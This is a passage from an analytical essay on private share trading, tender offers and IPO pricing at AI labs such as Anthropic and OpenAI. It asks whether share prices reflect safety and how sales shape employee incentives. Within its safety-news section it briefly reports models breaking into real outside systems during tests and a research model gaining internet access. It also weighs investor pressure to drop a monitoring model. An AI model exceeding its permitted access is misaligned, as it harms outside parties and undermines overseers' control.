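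That approach became the usual one. Fortune (2014) reported that SecondMarket handled more than $900 million of sales in the first half of 2014, compared with $250 million in all of 2013. A venture investor quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Better rules, long IPO* said that many companies had "learned from the headaches that Facebook had to deal with", and start-ups gradually tightened their rules on who could sell and to whom. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tender offers and transfer restrictions belong to this more controlled market, where former employees who want to sell shares depend much more on the company's goodwill than former Facebook employees did in 2010.

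### Does private trading improve how a company is run?

*The New Exit in Venture Capital* (Ibrahim, 2012) makes the main case for allowing shares to trade before a company lists. Shareholders of a listed company cannot ask the company for their money back, but they can sell their shares to someone else. Shareholders of a private company traditionally could do neither, which Ibrahim calls "investor lock-in". This left them with no credible threat against managers who performed badly or enriched themselves.

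Courts do little to protect shareholders who don't control the board. Founders usually control a start-up at first, and venture capitalists take over as they invest more. Ibrahim draws on two Delaware cases in which the court let whichever side controlled the board favour its own class of shares. In one, the directors took a risk that could benefit common shareholders but was more likely to wipe out what remained for the preferred ones. In the other, venture capitalists sold the company at a price that left the common shareholders with nothing. Ibrahim thinks a market for the shares protects both sides, because whoever feels mistreated can sell.

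Ibrahim also expects trading to reduce disputes about when to sell the company or take it public, because investors who need cash can sell their shares while founders who want to wait keep theirs. This may be the most useful part of the argument for safety, since a board under less pressure to produce cash for investors is freer to delay an IPO or a product.

The drawback is that people who can leave easily have less reason to complain. Ibrahim takes this point from the economist Albert Hirschman, who called the two responses "exit" and "voice". Venture capitalists who have sold their shares have no reason to monitor the founders, and employees who have sold theirs have less reason to work long hours. Ibrahim thinks the danger is modest because many sellers have already left the company and the others usually sell only part of their holding. The Facebook figures support the first reason.

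Ibrahim's evidence is thin, however. It rests largely on full interviews with six market participants, none of whom represented the sellers. The theory also assumes that managers fear losing shareholders. When a company is as popular as Facebook was in 2011, someone who paid more replaces a dissatisfied holder who sells, and management may not notice. Even if the threat of selling does work, it pushes managers towards what shareholders want, so it would make a lab more careful only if the shareholders wanted more care.

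Pollman (2012), in *Information Issues on Wall Street 2.0*, raises a different objection. The threat of selling disciplines managers only if buyers can tell a well-run company from a badly run one, and buyers of private shares often lack basic facts. Pollman identifies four problems in these markets: missing information, sellers who know more than buyers, undisclosed conflicts of interest, and insider trading. Insider trading was a concern at Facebook, which dismissed an employee in 2011 over a purchase of its shares on a private platform.

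Pollman proposes that companies be required to disclose a minimum of information before their shares can trade, and that regulators reconsider who counts as an accredited investor. A disclosure rule could in principle cover a lab's safety record as well as its accounts. But it would also give companies another reason to forbid trading, since a company that earns nothing from a secondary sale has little to gain by disclosing information to allow one.

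### Uber: a share sale that changed who had control

In 2017 Uber, the ride-hailing company, was in a fight over control. Its co-founder Travis Kalanick had resigned as chief executive under pressure from investors, but he kept shares with extra votes and the right to appoint directors. Benchmark, a venture capital firm and early investor, was suing him. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, then offered to lead a group that would buy a large block of shares from staff and early investors.

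The board tied this purchase to several changes. Each share would carry one vote, the board would gain new seats (including some for SoftBank), and Uber would aim to list in 2019. Benchmark agreed to drop its lawsuit if the deal went through. The deal went through in January 2018, and Uber listed in May 2019.

SoftBank's group paid existing holders much less per share than investors had paid in Uber's previous funding round. It also bought a smaller number of new shares from Uber at that round's price. This combination protects a company's official valuation. For example, a buyer who takes nine existing shares at $70 and one new share at $100 pays an average of $73, but newspapers can keep quoting the valuation based on $100.

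Holders accepted the discount because they had few other ways to get cash, which gave SoftBank its bargaining power. Ibrahim had expected trading to make control matter less, since unhappy shareholders could sell. At Uber, control changed because shareholders wanted to sell. The result was probably good for the company, because a founder whom many investors no longer trusted lost the power to outvote them. But a buyer could use the same method to remove a safeguard. If staff and investors can be paid only when a rule changes, they all have a personal reason to support the change.

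### WeWork: a share sale that the buyer cancelled

WeWork, which rents out office space, tried to go public in 2019. Its IPO filing revealed heavy losses and the unusual control its co-founder, Adam Neumann, had over the company. Investors lost interest, Neumann stepped down as chief executive, and the company withdrew the IPO. SoftBank, already a major investor, then agreed to rescue the company with new financing and a tender offer for shares held by Neumann, early investors and staff. Neumann gave up his voting control as part of the agreement.

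In April 2020 SoftBank cancelled the tender offer, arguing that WeWork had not met several of the offer's conditions, so nobody who had offered shares was paid. By SoftBank's account, most of those shares belonged to Neumann, his family and large investors, and current employees had offered only a small part. The employees were still in a worse position than Neumann, because he had already made a fortune from earlier share sales and many employees had not sold anything. Neumann and a committee of WeWork's directors sued, and in 2021 SoftBank settled by agreeing to a smaller purchase.

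SoftBank had gained control of WeWork months before it was due to pay the shareholders, so it could cancel the offer without losing control. Employees who learn that their company has arranged a tender offer may start to count on the money for a house or a tax bill. Until the offer closes, they also have a reason to avoid anything that might give the buyer an excuse to withdraw, such as criticizing the company publicly. OpenAI also had a tender offer pending during its board crisis in 2023.

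### Theranos: a valuation without evidence

Theranos said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Investors valued it at billions of dollars, although its own device could perform only a small number of tests, and those unreliably. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, with help from former employees, that the company was running most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. The SEC charged Theranos and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with fraud in 2018, and a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

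Theranos is a weaker precedent for share trading than the other three, because its valuation came mainly from funding rounds. It does show that a private valuation can prove very little. The investors who set the valuation relied on what Theranos told them, and later investors were reassured that others had already invested. Sceptics could decline to buy but had no practical way to bet against the company, so only optimists affected the price. More trading would not have corrected the price unless some traders had known how the company's blood-testing device performed.

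Pollman (2021) argues in *Private Company Lies* that the problem is general. American securities law forbids fraud in both private and public companies, but almost all the case law concerns public ones, and some of the largest private companies grow with little scrutiny and an extreme gap between what insiders and investors know. The share price could not reveal the fraud at Theranos. Employees and a journalist exposed it, but by then patients had received unreliable test results.

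### What carries over to AI labs

The lesson from Theranos applies only partly to AI labs. Anyone can use a lab's public models and compare them with a rival's, so a lab could hardly reach its valuation with a product that did not exist. Outsiders know much less about unreleased models, or about how thoroughly a lab tests them and how it responds to worrying results. Buyers of private shares have to rely on the lab for that information, as Theranos' investors did. If a lab were neglecting safety, investors would probably not learn of it from the share price before employees disclosed it.

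Facebook's experience with prices is a less certain guide to the AI labs. Private buyers sometimes pay well above what public investors will, but not always, and Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading. The pressure to list that Facebook faced under the 500-holder rule has largely gone. The labs have had much more control over when to list, and their need for money has mattered more than their number of shareholders.

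The need for capital is also the largest difference between the labs and Facebook. When Facebook raised $1.5 billion in 2011, it said it had no immediate plans for the money. Anthropic raised more than 40 times as much in a single round in 2026, to pay for computing power it needed. A company in that position has to listen to the investors who provide new capital. Someone who buys existing shares has less bargaining power, unless the lab badly wants its staff to be able to sell.

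A lab that does want this could face the kind of offer SoftBank made to Uber, but the body that guards the lab's mission would be an obstacle. Uber's board could trade away Kalanick's extra votes because he was a shareholder who would sell at the right price and had a lawsuit to settle. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no shares for a buyer to bid for. A buyer could still offer to buy everyone else's shares on the condition that the trust is weakened. Thousands of employees with most of their wealth in Anthropic stock would then have a reason to want the trustees to give way.

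## How well do these prices measure a lab's worth, and do they register safety?

The price of a private lab's shares reflects what the most eager buyers will pay for the few shares on offer. Even so, Anthropic's private share prices came fairly close to what public investors paid in November 2026. There is no clear sign that Anthropic's or OpenAI's share prices moved in response to safety news, and there are good reasons to think that prices would not reflect the worst risks at all.

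### How a price forms when few holders sell

So few holders of Anthropic shares are willing to sell that a handful of people set the price. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* that brokers could find almost nobody willing to sell. In September, a broker told Garfinkle that demand was probably three to five times supply.

Suppose a lab has a billion shares, and shareholders offer 0.1% of them, or one million, for sale. A thousand investors are interested, and each can afford 10,000 shares. Their opinions of what a share is worth range evenly from $200 to $1,200. There are only enough shares for 100 investors, so the 100 most optimistic outbid the rest and the price settles at about $1,100. Newspapers multiply this by a billion and report that the lab is worth $1.1 trillion. The typical investor among the thousand thinks it is worth $700 billion,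 but that opinion has no effect on the price.

Trades worth $1.1 billion produced that figure, and small changes in supply or demand would have changed it. If holders had offered 0.5% of the shares, the price would have had to fall to $700 to attract enough buyers, cutting the lab's implied valuation by $400 billion without any change in its business. If the 50 most optimistic investors had lost interest, the price would have dropped to $1,050, cutting the valuation by $50 billion.

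On a stock exchange, pessimists can push the price down by selling short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If everyone in the example who thought the shares too expensive could short 10,000 of them, the price would settle at about $650. Private shares are almost impossible to borrow, because the lender would need the lab's consent to transfer them, so pessimists can only decline to buy. The economist Edward Miller argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) that prices in such a market reflect the optimists' views and rise as disagreement grows. People disagree widely about what AI labs are worth. In October 2026 the research firm New Constructs said that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), while private buyers were paying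 about ten times that.

Perpetual futures let people bet against a private lab. On the morning Anthropic listed, traders on the crypto platform Hyperliquid had more than $388 million in open Anthropic contracts, according to 金融界's *1.5万亿美元AI巨无霸上市* (2026), a Chinese market report. That is tiny compared with the company's value. Because so few people can buy or sell the real shares, a low contract price does not force down the share price.

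Buyers also knew little about the lab's finances. Until Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, outsiders relied mostly on leaked revenue figures. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) calculated that to justify a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) of 40% to 50%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so its annualized revenue would have to grow five- to sevenfold. PitchBook estimated the margin at about 44% from data on computing use, and calculated that with a margin below 35% the company would be worth 70% to 81% less. For someone who bought in the summer, hundreds of billions of dollars of the implied valuation therefore depended on a margin that Anthropic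 had not published.

Private prices are not necessarily too high. Experienced buyers know that the most optimistic bidder tends to win, so they have a reason to bid less than they think the shares are worth. Many holders who refuse to sell work at the lab, and may be keeping their shares because they can see that it is doing well.

### Why unicorn valuations overstate value

Even an accurate price for one share can produce a misleading valuation. The newest investors usually buy preferred stock, but the implied valuation applies their price to all shares, including common stock, which has no liquidation preference and is worth less.

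In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) measured the resulting error for 135 American unicorns. They took the terms of each share class from the companies' legal filings and modelled what each class would receive in a range of possible sales and IPOs. They then calculated the total company value at which the newest investors would have paid a fair price for their shares.

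The reported valuations were on average 48% above this fair value, and 14 of them were more than 100% above it. Almost half of the companies (65) had a fair value below $1 billion, the threshold for a unicorn. The headline price overstated the value of common shares, the kind that staff mostly hold, by 56%. Many of the newest investors had strong protections. They ranked ahead of all other shareholders in 30% of the companies and had a guaranteed return in an IPO in 15%.

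The error was probably smaller at Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion, about a seventh of its May valuation. Its value would therefore have had to collapse before a liquidation preference mattered much. Anthropic says that after the listing, the Class A and Class N shares that investors own differ only in voting and conversion rights.

### Anthropic's prices in 2026

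Anthropic's listing allows a comparison between a lab's private share prices and a public one. The last column of the table gives the number of shares each source must have counted, which is the reported valuation divided by the share price. Dashes mark figures reported only as a valuation.

| Date (2026) | Where the price comes from | Price per share | Reported valuation | Shares counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
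| February | Series G funding round | – | $380 billion | – |
| April | Trades on Forge | – | about $1 trillion | – |
| Early May | Quote on Hiive | about $849 | $851 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Early May | Crypto tokens | – | $1.2 trillion, briefly up to $1.6 trillion | – |
| Mid-May | Crypto tokens after Anthropic's warning | – | $879 billion | – |
| 28 May | Series H funding round | – | $965 billion | – |
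| July | Secondary platforms | – | $1.2 trillion | – |
| September | Caplight | – | about $1.4 trillion | – |
| 10 November | Hyperliquid contract | $98 | about $1.7 trillion | 17.3 billion |
| 18 November | IPO price | $83 | about $1.5 trillion | 18.1 billion |
| 19 November, before trading | Contract from the broker IG | about $103 | $1.35 trillion | 13.1 billion |
| 19 November, open | Nasdaq | $111.50 | above $2 trillion | about 18 billion |
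| 19 November, close | Nasdaq | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | 13.4 billion |

The table has no separate row for tender offers because they usually use the price of a funding round. The $849 quote in May is not comparable with the $83 IPO price because Anthropic had about 13 times as many shares by November. It had presumably split its shares and issued new ones.

Reported valuations also depend on which shares are counted. On the day of the listing, Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) put Anthropic on track for a valuation of $2 trillion. A few hours later, Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a figure a third lower. The share price had fallen only 13% in between, so most of the difference came from counting different shares.

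Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a blog post researched partly with Anthropic's own model, gives two share counts from an amended prospectus. Anthropic would have 13.09 billion shares after the offering, or 15.93 billion including staff options and restricted stock units. The higher valuations imply about 18 billion, and it is not clear where the other two billion come from. The final offering was larger than the one Bot Mutiny examined. Going by the totals that Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed, this adds at most 0.6 billion shares, even if the earlier count left out those sold privately to Google, Nvidia and other partners.

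The prices also differ in how current they are. A funding round sets a price that remains the official figure until the next round. Platforms and data providers rely on recent trades and offers, which may be weeks old if few shares change hands. Tokens and futures trade constantly, but for most of the year their traders had no financial accounts or share count to base prices on. EconoTimes' *Anthropic-Linked Contracts Retreat From $1,980 After IPO Filing* (2026) reports that one contract stood at $1,869 on 26 October, when Anthropic had not yet announced how many shares it would sell or at what price.

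### How accurate the prices were

The contracts that traded just before the listing are the easiest to judge because they tracked the same share that Nasdaq was about to trade. On the morning of the listing, Hyperliquid's contract stood at about $100 and IG's at about $103. The German broker Lang & Schwarz had quoted up to $105 the day before. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reports that futures and informal pre-listing trading pointed to gains of 25% and 27% on the $83 IPO price. The shares opened above all of these prices and closed below them. *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they fell to nearly $97 within about half an hour. The contracts were 3% to 8% above the closing price.

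Hyperliquid's traders had done even better nine days earlier. On 10 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pre-IPO Contract Implies $98 Share Price Above Offer Range* (2026) reported their contract at $98, within 1% of the eventual close, when the company was proposing an IPO price of $70 to $78. Some of this accuracy was surely luck, since the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% on the day of the listing and the shares might have closed higher on a calmer day. The final IPO price of $83 was 15% below the close, but banks usually set an IPO price low so that the first buyers make a gain.

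Caplight's September figure of $1.4 trillion is harder to assess because the comparison depends on how many shares Anthropic has. The figure was 10% above the company's closing value if there are 13.09 billion shares, 10% below it if there are 15.93 billion, and 20% below it if there are 18 billion. The listing also raised about $118 billion, which added to Anthropic's value without any change in the business. Excluding that money makes the September price somewhat higher relative to the closing value. In each case, private buyers' valuation was within about a fifth of the closing value, more than two months in advance.

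Someone deciding whether to buy needs a more precise figure than a newspaper headline does. *Anthropic Isn't Public Yet, but Access Already Comes With a Markup* (Lasmarias, 2026) describes a seller offering more than $1 billion of existing shares through an SPV in November, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion plus a fee. With 13.09 billion shares, that works out at $107 to $122 a share, well above the first day's close. With 18 billion, it is $78 to $89, which would have been a bargain. A buyer who didn't ask for the price per share could not have known which price applied.

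The private market was also ahead of the official valuation. Forge's trades implied about $1 trillion in April, when the valuation from the latest funding round was still $380 billion, and the next round came out at $965 billion. But these prices were not independent, so their agreement may only mean that the markets were copying one another. Investors in a funding round can see what private buyers are paying, and crypto.news' *Anthropic’s on-chain pre-IPO market value jumps to $1.2 trillion* describes token prices and Forge's quotes influencing each other. The same article mentions a betting market that gave the highest odds, 39%, to a first-day closing value of $600 billion to $900 billion. The range these more cautious bettors favored was too low, whichever share count is used to calculate the closing value.

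The private share price also affected Anthropic's accounts. According to Stan, the company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through a one-off charge. Mowshowitz attributes about $80 billion of losses to notes that investors could convert into shares, because the cost of those notes on Anthropic's books rose with the share price.

A closing price on Nasdaq is also only a market estimate, which limits what this comparison can prove. Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold less than a tenth of the company in the IPO, so a minority of the shares still set the price for the rest. At least one analyst expected a share price of $150, or about $2 trillion for the company even on the lowest share count, while New Constructs estimated $144 billion. Neither figure is impossible, since Facebook's shares fell by more than half within four months of its IPO and then rose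 to many times the IPO price. Anthropic is also a single, favourable case. Companies whose private prices turn out to be badly wrong often never list, leaving no public price to compare.

### Do prices react to safety news?

The usual way to test whether prices register safety is an event study, which compares a share's price just before and just after some news and subtracts the overall market's movement. This requires frequent, reliable prices, but the public record for private labs consists mostly of snapshots taken weeks apart, and in early May Forge's and Hiive's prices for the same company differed by more than 15%. A 5% fall after an accident would not be visible in such data.

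In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the limits Anthropic had placed on military use of its models. The designation threatened the company's sales to the government and to military contractors, yet its implied valuation rose from $380 billion in February to about $1 trillion in April. If the designation lowered the price at all, the rise hid the effect. The rise probably had more to do with revenue, which in the first half of the year was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. A federal court ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a guide for investors.

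The dispute is an awkward test of whether share prices register safety in any case, because Anthropic got into trouble for keeping a restriction on its models. If investors had valued its shares lower as a result, they would have been punishing caution.

The summer intrusions are a better test because they were failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September. Its implied valuation rose by about a sixth, from $1.2 trillion on 10 July to about $1.4 trillion on 3 September, a period that included the first disclosures. None of the brokers and investors Garfinkle quoted in September mentioned the intrusions. One thought Anthropic was overpriced, but the group's main complaint was that they couldn't get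 enough shares.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's shares implied a valuation of $908 billion in July. In early September the head of Caplight told Garfinkle that demand for the shares had recovered somewhat from its low earlier in the year. This gives no sign that the first pause scared buyers away. There seems to be no published price close enough to the second pause to test its effect. Altman was also putting off the IPO in September, so either the pause or the delay could have caused a fall in price.

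The day before Anthropic listed, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", according to Constantin. Contracts on the shares were trading around the clock, and they still pointed to a gain of at least 20% the next morning. The shares opened 34% above the IPO price. Investors may reasonably have decided that the statement contained no new information, since it was a judgment about the company rather than a report of an accident.

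The same markets reacted to other news. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets on Anthropic fell by about 4% when its third-quarter revenue came out. Anthropic tokens lost 38% of their price after the company warned that unauthorised transfers were void. Traders evidently pay attention to revenue and to whether they will be paid. They may also react to safety news, but by amounts too small to see. Now that Anthropic has a daily public price, an event study of its next serious incident would be straightforward.

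### Why a price would miss a catastrophe

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion can release a model that will add $5 billion to its profits but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice what the release earns. But the law limits shareholders' liability, so they can lose only the $1 trillion their shares are worth, and their expected loss is $1 billion. On average the release leaves them $4 billion better off, so the lab's share price should rise on the news. Shareholders might lose even less if the victims could not prove in court that the lab was responsible.

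The risk that AI will kill everyone does not lower a lab's share price, because it reduces the value of money by the same proportion. Suppose investors believe the chance is 10%. A share that would otherwise be worth $100 is then worth $90 on average, but so is $100 in a bank account, since neither has any value if everyone dies. The share therefore still trades for $100. In general, a probability *p* of such a catastrophe multiplies the value of both the share and the money by 1 − *p*, so the price stays the same. Investors can't profit from shorting the shares either, because they would not be alive to spend the gains if they were right.

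Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that fear of this kind would raise interest rates, since people who doubt they will live to spend their savings have less reason to save. That may be right, but investors cannot use the general level of interest rates to tell a careful lab from a careless one.

Investors who wanted to weigh such risks would also have found little about them in Anthropic's prospectus. Mowshowitz, who often writes about the dangers of AI, found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and makes the company sound as normal as possible.

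### Lawsuits, regulation and customers

Most safety failures would be far smaller than this, and the lab would bear part of the loss. Customers may leave, victims may sue, and governments may restrict what the lab can sell. A share price can reflect all of these, sometimes very quickly. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty booster rocket, fell by almost 12% that day, while those of the other main contractors fell by about 3%. The official inquiry took months to trace the explosion to the booster. But some of Morton Thiokol's engineers had warned about the fault beforehand, and traders reacted only after seven people had died.

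Lawsuits against AI labs have so far been too small to matter much to investors. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and made the first payment of $450 million in August, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The whole settlement is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's May valuation, so the share price would barely have moved even if the market had priced it perfectly.

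Customers matter much more. If a valuation depends on revenue growing at least fivefold by 2030, an accident that made businesses distrust a lab's models could cost shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars. This gives investors a strong reason to care about the kinds of safety that customers notice.

The same reasoning can count against safety measures that customers don't notice. Suppose Anthropic ran a second model to monitor every answer the first gave, and this cost 10% of its revenue. Its gross margin would fall from about 44% to 34%, and by PitchBook's calculation the company would lose at least 70% of its value. That calculation may well exaggerate the drop, but an investor who believed it would want the monitoring switched off unless it brought in enough new business to pay for itself.

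## How does the chance to sell shares change what employees do?

Once employees have sold shares, they lose less money if their lab delays a model for safety reasons, and they can better afford to resign. Until then, the company decides whether and when they can sell, so employees have a reason to stay and avoid conflict. OpenAI's exit agreements used that power until 2024.

### How a lab's tender offer works

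A lab that lets current and former employees sell shares can require them to have worked there, or held their shares, for a minimum time. It can also set the price before a funding round has closed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned such a sale, called a tender offer, at the valuation it was then discussing with new investors. *Liquidity Is the New Comp*, an article in the share broker newsletter Augment Pulse, argues that tender offers have become a form of pay that labs use to keep researchers whom rivals are trying to hire.

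In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million because investors asked to buy more. About 75 people sold the maximum, for a total of roughly $2.25 billion, or a third of the money. The other sellers averaged about $8 million each.

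| Date | Lab | Amount sold | Valuation | Buyer | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | OpenAI | about $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank | at most $10 million each |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | – | $58 billion | Anthropic | – |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | outside investors | shares held for two years, at most $30 million each |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | less than $6 billion | $350 billion | outside investors | one year at the company |
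| August 2026 | OpenAI | about $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI | – |

*OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) reports the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, though some later accounts give about $400 billion. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reports the one-year condition for Anthropic's staff.

In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought shares from its employees, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese market report. A lab that buys back shares spends cash it could have used for computing power or safety research, but no outside buyer can attach conditions to the deal.

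Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, estimates that early employees and investors at the two labs sold about $14 billion of shares in the five years to June 2026. OpenAI's employees accounted for more than $9 billion of that, in at least eight sales. OpenAI's purchase in August increased the total by half.

Investors wanted to buy $6 billion of shares in Anthropic's 2026 tender offer, but employees offered less because many preferred to wait for the IPO, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. They were right to wait, since the company was worth more than three times as much when it listed. A tender offer therefore changes incentives least for the employees most confident in the company, because they keep their shares.

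### What Anthropic's staff could sell at the listing

Anthropic's lock-up lets employees sell their shares in stages. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) puts the first-day allowance at 315 million shares, which also covered former employees on the same terms. More shares become available to sell on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and about 1.7 billion more shortly after the annual results.

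Anthropic's seven founders each received about $280 million by selling shares in the IPO itself, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). That is only about 1.4% of each founder's stake, which Fore values at $19.9 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would still cost each founder nearly $2 billion.

### What a safety delay costs an employee

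An employee's loss from a safety delay can be written as a formula:

loss = stake × (1 − fraction sold) × fall in price

The stake is the value of everything the employee held before selling. At the IPO price of $83, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in stock awards, a mean of roughly $44 million each. The table shows how much an employee with the mean stake and one with a $10 million stake would lose if the company delayed a model and its share price fell by 10%.

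| Fraction already sold | Loss on a $44 million stake | Loss on a $10 million stake |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.4 million | $1 million |
| 10% | $4.0 million | $900,000 |
| 45% | $2.4 million | $550,000 |
| All | nothing | nothing |

The $10 million column is probably closer to a typical employee's position. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites a model's estimates that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million each and that about 600 early employees had more than $100 million. If those estimates are right, the median is not far above $10 million, and a small group of early employees raises the mean.

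Dividing the $232 billion by 5,300 also gives only a rough average. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the pool covers options and restricted stock units. The figure ignores tax and the $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise the options. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the founders hold options too, so part of the pool may belong to them. But the pool leaves out shares that employees already own outright.

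The 10% fall is only an assumption. According to an EconoTimes headline, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that safeguards against the theft of its models had delayed training by more than a month. Investors still bid the shares up on the first day. Ordinary trading can cause a larger fall than 10%. The shares dropped from $97.17 at their first close to $81.91 three trading days later, which cut the value of the employee pool by about $43 billion, or $8 million per employee on average. Employees who have been through that may worry less about a short delay, or they may be desperate to avoid another fall.

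Accidents also lower share prices. Suppose releasing the model on time carries a one-in-ten chance of an accident that would cut the price by 60%. The expected loss is 6%, less than the 10% loss from a delay, so an employee who cares only about money prefers to release on time. If the chance is one in five, the expected loss is 12% and the same employee prefers the delay.

Selling shares reduces an employee's financial losses from a delay and from an accident in the same proportion. The same option still pays better, but money matters less compared with everything else the employee cares about. Suppose an employee with $20 million in shares would give up $1 million to have a model tested properly. If the testing delays a release and cuts the share price by 10%, the employee loses $2 million, and so opposes the delay. After selling 60% of the shares, the employee would lose only $800,000,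 and so supports it. But when an accident is the larger financial risk, selling shares weakens the financial reason for caution.

The formula also assumes that the employee's opinion decides whether there is a delay. One engineer's objection rarely causes one, so the engineer's expected loss from a lower share price is small. The formula is more useful for executives and staff acting together. Anthropic's employees have a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters.

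### What an employee loses by leaving

An engineer who objects to a release may worry more about being dismissed than about the share price. The restricted stock units in the Anthropic pool were worth about $85 billion at the IPO price, or $16 million per employee on average, and none had met their service condition on the day of the listing. Employees who leave before meeting that condition generally lose the units. Selling vested shares gives an employee savings to live on but does not protect the unvested ones.

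Options can also make leaving expensive. Many companies give departing staff about 90 days to exercise vested options before they expire. Exercising 300,000 options at Anthropic's average exercise price of $2.91 costs $873,000. At a share price of $83, the gain is about $24 million, and a 40% tax rate would add a bill of $9.6 million. An employee who cannot sell any shares would therefore need more than $10 million in cash to leave without losing the options. A tender offer or a listing removes that obstacle.

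The same sale can help a lab keep some employees and make it easier for others to leave. *Sam Altman on AI bubble* (O'Brien, 2025) describes OpenAI's October 2025 share sale as designed to retain employees. A sale can do that if employees expect another one the next year and have more shares vesting in the meantime. But an employee whose shares have mostly vested, and who has sold enough to live on, has lost the main financial reason to stay.

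### Waiting for the next sale

The price in a tender offer is normally fixed before staff decide whether to sell, so a small fall in the lab's value does not affect what they receive. But the buyer could withdraw, as happened at WeWork, or the lab could postpone the sale, so staff have a reason to avoid a public crisis.

After a listing, the share price changes constantly, and the price on the dates when staff can sell matters most. Suppose an employee has $10 million in shares and plans to sell $4 million of them as soon as the lock-up allows. A week before that date, the company announces a delay and the price falls by 10%, but it recovers by the summer. The employee loses $400,000 on the shares sold and nothing on the rest. Without the planned sale, the whole loss would have been temporary.

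Spreading sales over many dates reduces this problem. If the employee sold the $4 million in ten equal parts and the price was down on only two of the dates, the loss would be $80,000. Anthropic's staged lock-up may help, although the large release after the annual results makes one date much more important than the others.

A private lab could announce the dates of its tender offers years ahead, which would make it harder for managers to bring a sale forward as a reward or postpone one when staff are restless. But a lab cannot promise that investors will want to buy on a particular date, so a fixed schedule would be credible only if the lab had the cash to buy the shares itself, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

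Longer holding periods are harder to judge. If delaying a release lowers the share price for a few months but a serious accident does lasting damage, an employee who cannot sell for five years has more reason to prefer the delay. But a long holding period also keeps employees dependent on the company, which may discourage them from criticising it. The least harmful holding period would start when the employee receives the shares and stay the same if the employee leaves.

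Under insider-trading law, an employee who knows about a serious incident that isn't public may not be allowed to sell shares until the company discloses it. Employees who want to sell therefore have a reason to want prompt disclosure, but also a reason to avoid looking for problems.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox published an investigation by Kelsey Piper into OpenAI's exit agreements, which forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to reveal that this rule existed. Staff at the time held "profit participation units", which entitled them to a share of future profits and which they could normally sell only through the company's tender offers. Employees who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and then broke it, could lose units that had already vested.

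Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. The units he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

A second Vox article, based on leaked documents, reported that OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers. This threat was subtler than cancelling their units, because a critic excluded from a sale still owns the units and so has a less obvious loss to take to court. But the critic may never be able to sell them while the company is private.

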